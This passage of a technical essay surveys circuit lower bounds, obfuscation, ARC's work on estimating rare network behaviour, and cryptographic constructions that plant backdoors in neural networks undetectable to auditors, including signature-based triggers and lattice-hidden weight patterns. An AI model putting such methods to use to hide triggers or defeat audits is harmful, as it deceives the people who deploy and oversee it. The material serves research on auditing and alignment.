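Threshold gates limit this method. In Wu and Wang's version, each majority gate with d inputs multiplies the counting work by d + 1. The proof therefore works only for circuits with at most about n/log n such gates, where n is the number of circuit inputs, while a TC0 circuit may have any polynomial number.

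A predictor could also be a second network, smaller than the original and just as shallow. The known bounds are weak here too, and no strong bounds are known even for threshold circuits of depth three. Krishnan and Mossel describe proving a superpolynomial lower bound against TC0 for an explicit function (one given by a definite rule, not just shown to exist by counting) as a central open problem. They also proved that an explicit yes-or-no function would lie outside TC0 if no ReLU network of constant depth, polynomial width and reasonable precision could compute it, so finding such a function would solve the same open problem.

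Such a result would not directly answer the question about predictors, because a function that a fixed-depth network computes is already in TC0. The question needs a lower bound such as n² for a function inside the class. If nobody can show that any explicit function needs more than polynomial size, it is no surprise that finer distinctions are also out of reach. At depth two, Kane and Williams proved the first lower bounds on the number of gates that grow faster than linearly. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR*, proved a stronger bound on the number of wires, though for a function in E^NP.

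| Kind of circuit | Class of the hard function | Size it needs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input gates, any depth | P | About 3.5n gates | Mishra and Santhanam |
| Two-input gates, any depth | E^NP | On the order of n√(log n) gates | OpenAI |
| Two-input gates and about n/log n majority gates, any depth | E^NP | On the order of n√(log n) gates | Wu and Wang |
| Threshold gates, depth two | P | On the order of n^(3/2)/log³ n gates | Kane and Williams |
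| Threshold gates, depth two | E^NP | On the order of n³/log¹² n wires | Nag |

The closest result to the required theorem came from outside cryptography. Suppose a network receives n lists of bits, each about (log n)² long, and reports whether any two lists have no 1 in the same position. A constant-depth circuit can check all roughly n²/2 pairs at once. Ryan Williams showed in 2005 that no algorithm can solve this problem in, say, n^1.99 steps if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. (The hypothesis is that deciding whether a formula with n variables has a solution takes close to 2ⁿ steps when clauses may be long.) The network has no key, so knowing its weights would not have helped predict its output faster. But the strong hypothesis implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's model refuted in October 2026. The premise of Williams's proof is therefore false,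 and a quadratic lower bound for this problem now needs other support.

### A shorter description

PRFs are designed to have short descriptions, so a network that computes one can be described in far fewer bits than its weights take up. The trillion gates of the Naor–Reingold network follow from a short program and less than 5 kilobytes of data, made up of 129 key numbers of 256 bits each, together with P, Q and g. Most functions can't be shortened this way. There are fewer than 2^(m−100) programs shorter than m − 100 bits, so at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of all m-bit tables has a description that saves more than 100 bits.

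A short description may exist but be impossible to find. Delerablée, Lepoint, Paillier and Rivain formalized this idea in *White-Box Security Notions for Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (2013). White-box cryptography concerns encryption software that runs on the attacker's own device, such as a television decoder, where the attacker can read every instruction. The publisher has a short key but distributes a deliberately large program. The program is incompressible if no efficient attacker who has it can produce a program below a set size that correctly encrypts all but a small fraction of messages. One use is to keep pirated copies large.

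One of their constructions raises the message to a secret power modulo N, where N is a product of two primes. The powers of any number modulo N repeat after a certain number of steps, which only someone who can factor N knows. Modulo 33, for example, they repeat every 10 steps, so raising a message to the power 3 gives the same result as raising it to the power 103. The publisher releases the long exponent and keeps the short one. If an attacker found a shorter exponent that worked, the difference between the two would be a multiple of the repeat length, and from such a multiple one can factor N. (This reasoning covers only programs that use a smaller exponent. Ruling out every other kind of short program takes further assumptions.)

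A PRF gives a simpler example for networks. Suppose a network stores a table of a million 128-bit PRF values in its weights and looks up entries, and the key has been deleted. The table takes 16 megabytes, though a 16-byte key and a short program could replace it. Suppose also that an efficient algorithm could turn the table into an efficient program that is 100 bits shorter. It would succeed on a random table with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it would distinguish the PRF from a random function. If the PRF is secure, therefore, even someone who can see every weight can't efficiently compress the network this way. Yet the network is as fast as a network could be, since each output takes one lookup.

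Under standard assumptions, a network can therefore be incompressible even to someone with white-box access, but this depends on how the designer wrote the function down. If the designer had left the key in the weights, the network would be easy to compress but its outputs would be the same, so any theorem about outputs alone would apply equally to both versions.

### What weights reveal beyond the outputs

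If a network could be scrambled so thoroughly that its weights were no more useful than the ability to query it, hardness results for black-box access would carry over to white-box access. Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no general method can scramble programs this thoroughly.

They defined an ideal obfuscator as an algorithm that rewrites any program as an equivalent one, so that whatever can be computed efficiently from the new program can also be computed efficiently from queries. Their counterexample starts with two random secrets, α and β, and two programs:

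- C outputs β on the input α and 0 on every other input.
- D takes a program as its input and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β.

Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can give C's code to D and get the answer 1, but someone limited to queries has no code for C. With 128-bit secrets, each query to C finds α with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so C appears to output 0 every time, and D outputs 0 for any program this person can write. Only the holder of the code would notice if the designer replaced C with a program that always outputs 0.

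For circuits there is a complication, because D has a fixed number of input wires and may be too small to take in the code of C. Barak and colleagues solved this by merging everything into one function that handles four kinds of request:

1. Given x, it returns C(x).
2. On request, it returns the bits of α in encrypted form.
3. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it returns the encrypted output of that gate.
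4. Given a list of encrypted bits, it returns a further secret if they decrypt to β.

Someone who has the code asks for the encrypted α, then uses the third kind of request to evaluate the circuit for C gate by gate. This produces an encrypted β, which they submit in the fourth kind of request to get the secret. Someone who can only make queries has no circuit that turns α into β, so they cannot get the secret this way.

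Each request involves decrypting and encrypting only a limited number of bits. Threshold circuits can do this in constant depth using the Naor–Reingold functions, so the theorem extends to TC0 if factoring is hard. The attack runs the network many times, but the network itself stays shallow. Some fixed-depth networks therefore contain a secret that nobody can feasibly extract through queries, but that anyone with any version of the weights can extract.

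The theorem concerns functions built to be impossible to obfuscate, and it doesn't imply that the weights of an ordinary network reveal anything. It also doesn't rule out indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker guarantee that is enough for some backdoors. Even an ideal obfuscator would not have ruled out a faster predictor for a network, because its definition treats all polynomial running times alike. An optimised copy that ran a thousand times faster would still be allowed.

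### Averages that are easier than outputs

Suppose a network computes 40 bits of a PRF from a 128-bit input and fires only if all 40 are 1. Finding out whether it fires on a particular input requires running it or doing the equivalent arithmetic. Estimating its average over all inputs takes almost no computation. If the bits behave like independent coin flips, the network fires with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about once in a trillion inputs. Someone sampling inputs at random would need about a trillion runs to see it fire once.

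Independence is a safe assumption here because the function is a PRF. If the true firing rate were 20% higher than expected, a tester with 2⁵⁰ random inputs would count about 1,229 firings, compared with about 1,024 for a random function. That excess is more than six standard deviations, enough for the tester to tell that the function was not random. A PRF that withstands testers of this size must therefore have close to the expected average for nearly every key. Pseudorandomness thus allows someone who knows the design but not the weights to predict the average, even though it prevents them from predicting single outputs.

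The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to use this kind of reasoning to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Estimating the alarm rate by sampling the detector directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

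The idea goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which proposed a search for heuristic estimators. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a quantity, such as the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1, and arguments about that quantity, and returns a best guess. It treats two quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are connected.

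That default can be badly wrong. Suppose instead that only the first 39 bits in the example come from the PRF, and the last bit is 1 exactly when an even number of the others are 1. Any 39 of the 40 bits still look like independent coin flips. But if the first 39 are all 1, the last is 0, so the network never fires and the estimate of 2⁻⁴⁰ is wrong. A one-line explanation is enough to correct the estimate, while exposing the error by sampling would take several trillion runs.

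Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always tell from a network's weights whether its average output is exactly zero. Let G be a pseudorandom generator in TC0 that turns 128 bits into 256, and consider a network that stores a 256-bit string y in its weights and outputs 1 only when G(x) = y. If the designer computed y by running G on a random seed, the network outputs 1 on at least one input. If the designer chose y at random, the network almost certainly never outputs 1. An efficient algorithm that could tell these two networks apart would break the generator. However, their averages differ by only about 2⁻¹²⁸, whereas a few million random inputs would be enough to distinguish an average above one in a million from zero.

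Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that if P = NP, an efficient algorithm can approximate even very small averages of this kind. Proving hardness here without any assumption would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

ARC has already beaten sampling for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain feedforward networks with n units per layer and Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm passes a statistical summary of the inputs through the network layer by layer, rather than individual inputs. The summary consists of cumulants: the mean of each unit, the covariance of each pair, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian. An exact formula gives the effect of each weight matrix on the cumulants. For the nonlinear units, the algorithm uses a truncated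 series with enough terms for the required accuracy.

Wu and colleagues proved that their method reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem applies to constant-depth networks with polynomial units and requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling with the same compute for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate for four.

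The advantage over sampling was largest for rare events. The researchers replaced the last layer of units with threshold gates that fire when their input exceeds 3. The algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much compute as 5,695 sampled runs, which would usually produce no firings.

The method works less well on deeper networks. At eight hidden layers, its most elaborate version did worse than sampling at this width. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on it, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest also uses random networks. For trained networks and networks designed by an adversary, Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator will need to know how the weights were produced.

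### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) hopes for trained networks depend on a broader belief that whenever a network does something far too unlikely to be chance, its structure contains a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics in general. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates can all be run backwards.

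For a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output, and the probability that none did would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation of polynomial length, and that accepts some explanation for every circuit with the property but none for 99% of random circuits. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever an instance of an NP problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most theorists doubt this. The 1% allowance lets the checker accept some circuits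 on evidence that falls short of proof.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise the "coincidence" would not be surprising. In a deep random ReLU network, the outputs on different inputs become more alike with each layer. They showed that the correlation fades instead if the nonlinear unit averages to zero over Gaussian inputs, which can be achieved by subtracting about 0.4 from each ReLU's output. The coincidence they propose is that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative.

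They argue that if the conjecture is true, it is evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and some could turn up inside AI models. Even if it is true, though, the conjecture guarantees only that explanations exist, and they may be hard to find. In the network that compares G(x) with y, the 128-bit seed is an explanation of why the network can fire, but finding it is as hard as breaking the generator.

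The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to address this problem by building the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives obfuscation as the reason, because standard analysis of deliberately obfuscated weights would be hopeless in the worst case. The post overstates indistinguishability obfuscation by describing it as hiding everything except input-output behaviour, an ideal that Barak and colleagues ruled out in general. Indistinguishability obfuscation still hides enough to justify the plan. But the plan only helps an auditor who can observe the training, not one who receives the finished weights from somebody else.

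### Explaining a network and predicting it

Explaining how a network works does not necessarily provide a fast way to get its outputs. For example, the Naor–Reingold network can be explained in a page, every weight has a known purpose, and there is a proof of why the outputs look random.

The explanation replaces a trillion gates with a few hundred multiplications. It also relates outputs to each other, since switching input bit i from 0 to 1 raises the output to the power aᵢ. In the toy example with P = 23 and the key (3, 5, 7), the output for 01 is 12, and 12⁵ leaves remainder 18, which is the output for 11. But computing the output for a new 128-bit input still requires the arithmetic. Tables make it several times faster, and no known method avoids it. Whether such a method exists is a question about lower bounds, and understanding the network better would not settle it.

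Prediction without explanation is also possible. A table of recorded outputs predicts those outputs perfectly but explains nothing. ARC's explanations fall somewhere between the two. They are meant for an algorithm to use, and ARC expects they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Such an explanation might show that a model fails on one in a trillion inputs without giving anyone a way to find one of those inputs.

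## Backdoors built from digital signatures

A rare failure is more dangerous if someone knows which inputs trigger it. A dishonest trainer can build a network that misbehaves only on certain inputs and keep the method for producing them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor and proved that any model can be given one that nobody can detect efficiently by testing its outputs.

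In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and either approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications the company has never seen, and it performs well. But the company has built it so that a small change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, leads to approval. The company can sell these changes to customers whom the bank would have refused.

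### Honest and backdoored training

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, Train, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h. A backdoor consists of two further efficient algorithms:

- **Backdoor** takes examples from the same source and returns a classifier ĥ together with a backdoor key.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a fixed small distance of x such that ĥ(x′) ≠ ĥ(x).

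The distance can be the number of coordinates that change, for example. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the output of Train from the classifier that Backdoor returns, except with negligible advantage. For black-box undetectability, the algorithm can only query the classifier. (White-box undetectability, which also lets it read the weights, is a stronger property and needs different constructions.)

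Undetectability implies that the backdoored classifier is about as accurate as the honest one. Otherwise, someone could tell them apart by measuring their accuracy on ordinary data. Triggers must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary applications, and the bank can't detect the backdoor by testing accuracy.

### A backdoor with a password

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version of the backdoor that uses no cryptography. The designer divides the input bits into n groups and chooses a secret string v of n bits. The backdoored network checks whether the parity of each group matches the corresponding bit of v. If all n parities match, one designated input bit determines the output. Otherwise, the network behaves like the original network.

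Someone who knows v needs to flip at most one bit per group, plus the designated bit. For example, the groups 110, 001 and 111 have parities 0, 1 and 1. If v is 101, flipping one bit in each of the first two groups opens the backdoor.

This version is already black-box undetectable, without any unproved assumption. Each query matches exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible strings, so even a tester with unlimited computing power who makes q queries matches v with probability at most q/2ⁿ. With n = 128 and 2⁴⁰ queries, this bound is 2⁻⁸⁸.

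Anyone who learns v can use the backdoor. An auditor can read v from the weights, and a customer who knows the grouping can work it out from a single altered application. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the same weakness in another backdoor activated by one secret value, where an observer who sees the value once can create many triggers. Digital signatures solve this problem because each trigger needs its own signature.

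### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme has three efficient algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The second uses the signing key to compute a signature σ on a message m. The third, Verify, uses the verification key to accept or reject the pair (m, σ).

The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient attacker who has the verification key can produce a new message-signature pair that Verify accepts, except with negligible probability. This must hold even if the attacker has obtained signatures on many messages of its choice.

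In the 1970s, Leslie Lamport devised a way to build digital signatures from a one-way function f. For each position in the message, the signer picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the value of f on each. To sign 101, the signer reveals the 1-string for the first position, the 0-string for the second and the 1-string for the third. Anyone can check the signature by applying f to these strings and comparing the results with the published values. To turn it into a signature on 100, a forger would have to invert f on the published value for 0 in the third position. Each set of strings can safely sign only one message, since signatures on 101 and 010 together reveal every string.

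Naor and Yung showed that a signature scheme that can sign many messages can be built from a special kind of hash function. Rompel (1990), in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures*, showed how to build such hash functions from any one-way function. Katz and Koo (2005), in *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions*, pointed out that nobody had published a complete proof of Rompel's step. Signatures therefore exist under the same assumption as pseudorandom functions, which is that some one-way function exists. That could still be true even if an attack broke factoring or one family of lattices.

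### Why testing finds nothing

The signature backdoor splits the input into three parts, (w, b, σ). In the loan example, w is most of the application, b is a single bit, and σ is a block of n bits that could hold a signature. The backdoored model contains the original model h and a verification key:

- If Verify accepts σ as a signature on (w, b), the model outputs the answer that b stands for.
- Otherwise it outputs h(w, b, σ).

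The backdoor key is the signing key. To activate the backdoor, the company sets b to the answer it wants, signs (w, b) and replaces σ with the new signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits. With a 512-bit signature and a million-bit input, that is about 0.05% of the input.

Now suppose a tester can tell ĥ from h with advantage ε. The models give the same answer to every query that doesn't contain a valid signature, so the tester must, with probability at least ε, send a query that contains one.

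A forger given only a verification key could exploit this by training h honestly, adding the verifier to get ĥ, and running the tester on ĥ. It checks each query with Verify and outputs the first valid signature it finds. This is a forgery because the forger was given no signatures, and it succeeds with probability at least ε. If the scheme is unforgeable, ε must be negligible. The number of queries does not weaken the bound, because the forger can recognise a valid signature.

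The argument also covers someone who has the weights of both models. The weights contain the verification key but not the signing key, so the forger could have supplied them itself. Therefore no efficient search can find an input on which h and ĥ differ, although every application has a nearby trigger. This applies to searches that follow gradients through the network as well as to random spot checks.

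Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The trainer can add the backdoor to a finished model without access to the training data. Black-box undetectability alone doesn't require one-way functions, as the password version shows. One-way functions make triggers hard to find for someone who has the weights or has seen other triggers.

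### Why one trigger does not lead to another

Non-replicability means that seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares two attackers who try to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. Both have the model, but only one can ask for triggers near inputs of its choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with triggers, some efficient attacker without them succeeds almost as often.

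The attacker may not simply return a trigger that it received. (The published definition bars such a trigger only as the second input of the pair. The rule has to cover both inputs, because otherwise the attacker could win by listing the trigger first and the original application second.)

To prove the property, we build an attacker without triggers from one with triggers. The new attacker generates its own signing and verification keys, puts its verification key into the model, and runs the attacker with triggers on the result. It can sign every trigger that this attacker requests. Because the scheme is unforgeable, the pair this attacker returns almost certainly contains no valid signature under either verification key. Both versions of the model therefore agree with h on these inputs, so the pair also works on the original backdoored model.

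The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are inputs they misclassify after a small change. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) gives a simpler definition, which requires that nobody with only the model can find any such change. A classifier whose natural adversarial examples are easy to find can't meet this requirement, with or without a backdoor.

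Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether someone without the key could find equally strong adversarial examples. If someone could, the key would give its holder little advantage.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues partly answer this by comparing how many bits must change. If a classifier errs on 1% of all million-bit inputs, about 99% of inputs are within 3,000 bit flips of a mistake. A backdoor with a 512-bit signature needs at most 513 flips and works on every application. The key holder also knows which bits to flip, whereas the counting argument proves only that a mistake exists nearby. The advantage is clearest when the classifier has no adversarial examples of its own, because then only the key holder can find any.

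### Verification in four layers

A verifier that needed hundreds of layers would not fit in a shallow network. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by having the signer do the sequential work. The new signature includes the value on every wire of the circuit that verifies the old one. The network then only has to check that each gate's recorded output matches its recorded inputs, and it can check all the gates at once. For an AND gate with inputs a and c and output e, there are three conditions:

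- e = 0 or a = 1
- e = 0 or c = 1
- e = 1 or a = 0 or c = 0

One layer of OR gates and a single AND gate can check such conditions for the whole circuit, however deep it is. This makes the signature longer, so activating the backdoor changes more bits. The backdoored version of a network of depth d then has depth max(c, d), where c is a fixed constant.

For certain lattice signatures, the depth is max(d, 4). The scheme comes from Cash, Hofheinz and colleagues (2011), in *Bonsai Trees, or How to Delegate a Lattice Basis*. Each message determines a lattice, and its signature is a short nonzero vector in that lattice, which is hard to find without a secret basis of short vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues write the message and signature as bits. The verifier checks several equations, each of which requires a weighted sum z of products of message bits and signature bits to equal a target t modulo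 q. Their network does this in four layers:

1. Threshold gates multiply each message bit by each signature bit.
2. Each equation has a unit that computes sin(π(z − t)/q), which is 0 exactly when the equation holds.
3. Threshold gates check that each result is close to 0.
4. A final gate checks that all the equations hold.

Threshold gates can replace the sine units in the same way that they compute parity. Suppose q = 8, t = 3 and z is at most 20. The second layer has gates for z ≥ 3, z ≥ 4, z ≥ 11, z ≥ 12, z ≥ 19 and z ≥ 20. Alternately adding and subtracting their outputs gives 1 if z is 3, 11 or 19, and 0 otherwise.

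The third layer then needs only two gates, which add up these totals for all the equations. One fires if every equation holds and b = 1, and the other if every equation holds and b = 0. They feed into the original model's output gate, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight, both large enough to override all the other inputs. The verifier therefore fits into any threshold circuit of depth four or more without adding a layer.

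If the lattice problem is hard, every family of polynomial-size threshold circuits with constant depth of at least four has a backdoored version that has the same depth and is also polynomial in size. Restricting a network's depth therefore doesn't protect a black-box auditor. The lattices in this scheme are unstructured, so the quantum attack of November 2026 does not apply to them.

The method that records every wire uses only AND, OR and NOT gates, so signature backdoors don't require threshold gates and can also be built into AC0 circuits. The algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan can learn AC0 circuits from random examples in quasipolynomial time, but a learner can predict a network on almost all inputs and still miss the triggers, which random examples almost never include. A network can therefore be impossible to audit by testing even if its ordinary outputs are easy to predict.

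In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues placed cryptographic checks inside transformers to create backdoors that a defender cannot trigger even with full access to the model.

### What the weights reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the verifier from someone who reads the weights. Michael Kim, one of the researchers, said in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) that the verifier could be separate Python code attached to the network. The lattice version looks more like an ordinary trained network, but the researchers couldn't prove that it is hard to recognise. In the version with only threshold gates, the two huge weights on the output gate would be an obvious clue.

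An auditor who recognises the verifier learns that someone may be able to control the model, but still can't produce a trigger. Finding a verifier also doesn't prove that the trainer was dishonest. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses the same construction to watermark models, so that owners can prove a copy is theirs, and to ensure that only authorised users get correct answers.

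## Backdoors hidden from an auditor who reads every weight

Someone who reads the weights of a model with a signature backdoor may recognise the verifier, even though they can't produce a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor white-box undetectable if an efficient auditor who reads the weights still can't tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

These results bear more directly on auditing than pseudorandom functions do. Anyone with the weights can predict the network's output by running it, but an auditor can't find a trigger by running it. The auditor's only real advantage over a customer is being able to read the weights, and white-box undetectability removes that advantage, even for an auditor with far more computing power than the network uses.

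### Random weights with a hidden pattern

Goldwasser and colleagues start from a training method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer of m cosine units:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

The trainer draws each weight vector gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and each phase bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then trains only the output weights wᵢ.

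A dishonest trainer changes only the source of the vectors gᵢ, choosing them so that, for some secret vector s, every inner product ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. Adding s to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly half a turn, plus some whole turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. The weighted sum therefore changes sign, which flips the label.

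For example, let g = (0.9, 1.7) and s = (2, 1), so that ⟨g, s⟩ = 1.8 + 1.7 = 3.5. With x = (0.3, 0.2) and b = 0.1, the unit computes cos(2π · 0.71), which is about −0.25. When the input is x + s, it computes cos(2π · 4.21), which is about +0.25.

The inner products are only approximately half-integers, so the reversal is also approximate. If each inner product is within one millionth of a half-integer, each cosine is off by at most 0.0000063. With a million units and an output weight vector of Euclidean length 1, the sum is off by at most 0.0063. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the sum is always far enough from zero for such an error not to matter.

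Cryptographers call the distribution of the tampered weights "Gaussian pancakes". The vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of s and are ordinary Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. If s has length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, so about 120 of them fit within three standard deviations of the centre. The layers blur together when the vectors are projected onto any other direction. Even along s, the average and variance are almost exactly those of a Gaussian, so searching for a direction of unusual variance does not reveal the layers.

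An auditor who guessed the secret s could quickly confirm it by computing the inner products, but finding s is hard. The guarantee is therefore computational, and an auditor with unlimited time could find s by searching.

### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

The theorem states that if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of network apart, even if it is given the training data as well as the weights. The result holds for any data and any efficient method of fitting the output weights, including methods designed to make the classifier robust, as long as the sum stays away from zero.

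To prove it, suppose someone has a program that detects the backdoor. An algorithm that wants to tell Gaussian vectors from layered ones can use it as follows:

1. Take m of the unknown vectors as the hidden weights of a network.
2. Choose the phases and fit the output weights in the ordinary way.
3. Run the detector on the finished network and repeat its verdict.

The result is exactly an honest network if the vectors were Gaussian and exactly a backdoored one if they were layered, so the algorithm has the same advantage as the detector.

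The next link leads to continuous LWE. Each of its samples pairs a Gaussian vector y with a number z between 0 and 1, and z is either random or computed from y and a hidden direction. The algorithm keeps only the vectors whose z is close to one half. A cutoff of 0.001 on either side keeps about one sample in 500. If z was random, the remaining vectors are still Gaussian. If z was computed from y, their inner products with a fixed secret vector are all close to half-integers, so the vectors form layers.

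In 2021, Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for continuous LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case problems on unstructured lattices. The quantum attack of November 2026 does not affect these lattice problems.

The trainer can confine the secret s to a few coordinates and leave the weights on the others purely Gaussian. For d inputs and any constant c, the theorem allows s to have d^(1/c) nonzero coordinates and length 2d^(1/(2c)). With a million inputs and c = 3, activating the backdoor changes 100 coordinates and moves the input a distance of 20.

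A smaller change weakens the guarantee, because the lattice problem in the proof has only as many dimensions as the secret s has nonzero coordinates. The smallest standard version of the ML-KEM encryption scheme uses 512 dimensions, and matching that would require s to have 512 nonzero coordinates and a length of about 45. An auditor would also have to find out which coordinates of s are nonzero, but the proof does not account for that difficulty.

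The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not expose the backdoor unless it also covered how those numbers were drawn. However, anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to obtain s. Unlike a signature backdoor, this one can be used by anyone once a single such pair leaks.

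### A weaker version with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a version for a network that averages the outputs of m random ReLU units and accepts the input if the average exceeds a threshold. The secret is a direction with few nonzero coordinates along which the weights have variance 1 + θ instead of 1. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem.

To activate the backdoor, the trainer adds λ times the secret direction to the input. For an input of length 1 perpendicular to the secret direction, this raises the variance of each unit's weighted sum from 1 to 1 + λ²(1 + θ). A ReLU unit's average output is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of its weighted sum. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the variance rises to 9, so the average output triples from 0.4 to 1.2 and passes the threshold. The backdoor can turn a refusal into an acceptance but not the reverse.

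The published parameters are too loose to hide the backdoor. They allow θ to be a constant while the secret has far fewer than √d nonzero coordinates, and a simple test then finds the secret. For example, with a million inputs, a million units, θ = 1 and a secret spread evenly over 32 coordinates, the weights attached to each of those coordinates have a variance of about 1.031. The sampling error of a variance estimated from a million units is about 0.0014, so the 32 coordinates stand out clearly.

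Spreading the secret over 1,000 coordinates hides it from this test, because each variance then rises by only 0.001. But the auditor can add up the squares of all the weights. In a network without a backdoor, the total is about 10¹², with a standard deviation of 1.4 million, and the backdoor adds 1 million. Guessing from the total alone, the auditor is right about 64% of the time.

That advantage is far from negligible, so this version isn't undetectable in the strict sense. The sparse PCA assumption can support at most the claim that no efficient auditor is right almost every time. The cosine network passes both tests because its layered weights have almost exactly the right variance in every direction.

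### Whether these networks are in TC0

The theorems cover networks with real-valued weights, but threshold circuits work with bits. To place the cosine network in TC0, its designer has to round the weights without breaking or revealing the backdoor.

Rounding the weights cannot help the auditor, who could have rounded them anyway, and it does little harm to the backdoor. In the example with 100 nonzero coordinates and length 20, an error of 2⁻³² in each weight changes ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ by at most 200 · 2⁻³², or about 0.00000005. In general, the number of bits per weight only has to grow in proportion to log d.

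A threshold circuit can then compute the network in a constant number of layers. Each inner product is a sum of many products, which TC0 can compute. The circuit drops its whole-number part, since whole turns don't affect a cosine, and evaluates the cosine with a truncated power series. Thirteen terms give an error below 10⁻¹³, and greater accuracy takes more terms but no more depth. Finally, the circuit computes a weighted sum of the cosines and compares it with zero.

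So if continuous LWE is hard, TC0 contains backdoored networks that no efficient auditor can distinguish from honest ones, even by reading every weight. The same argument applies to the ReLU network, which needs no power series.

### Obfuscated networks

A white-box backdoor that also resists copying requires stronger tools. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), applied directly, was too weak to hide their signature-based backdoor. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* solves this problem by adding a pseudorandom generator G. It proves that if iO and one-way functions exist, a trainer can plant a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor in any network that goes through an obfuscation step.

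The honest trainer in this theorem trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest trainer does the same but adds a hidden branch before the obfuscation. Ignoring the signature check for a moment, the proof compares three circuits:

- The first is the honest circuit, padded to the same size as the others.
- The second has an extra branch that opens only if G maps part of the input to a stored string y, where y is random. Almost certainly, no input fits y, so the branch never opens and the circuit behaves exactly like the honest one.
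- The third is the same, except that the trainer computed y by running G on a secret seed. Now the branch can open.

iO hides the difference between the honest circuit and the one whose branch never opens, since they have the same size and behaviour. The security of G hides whether y is random or has a seed. An efficient auditor therefore can't tell the honest network from the backdoored one.

The full construction also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. The version for language models hides the seed in the wording of a prompt, under the assumption that a method for doing so exists. This version has no signatures, so the paper leaves non-replicability for language models open.

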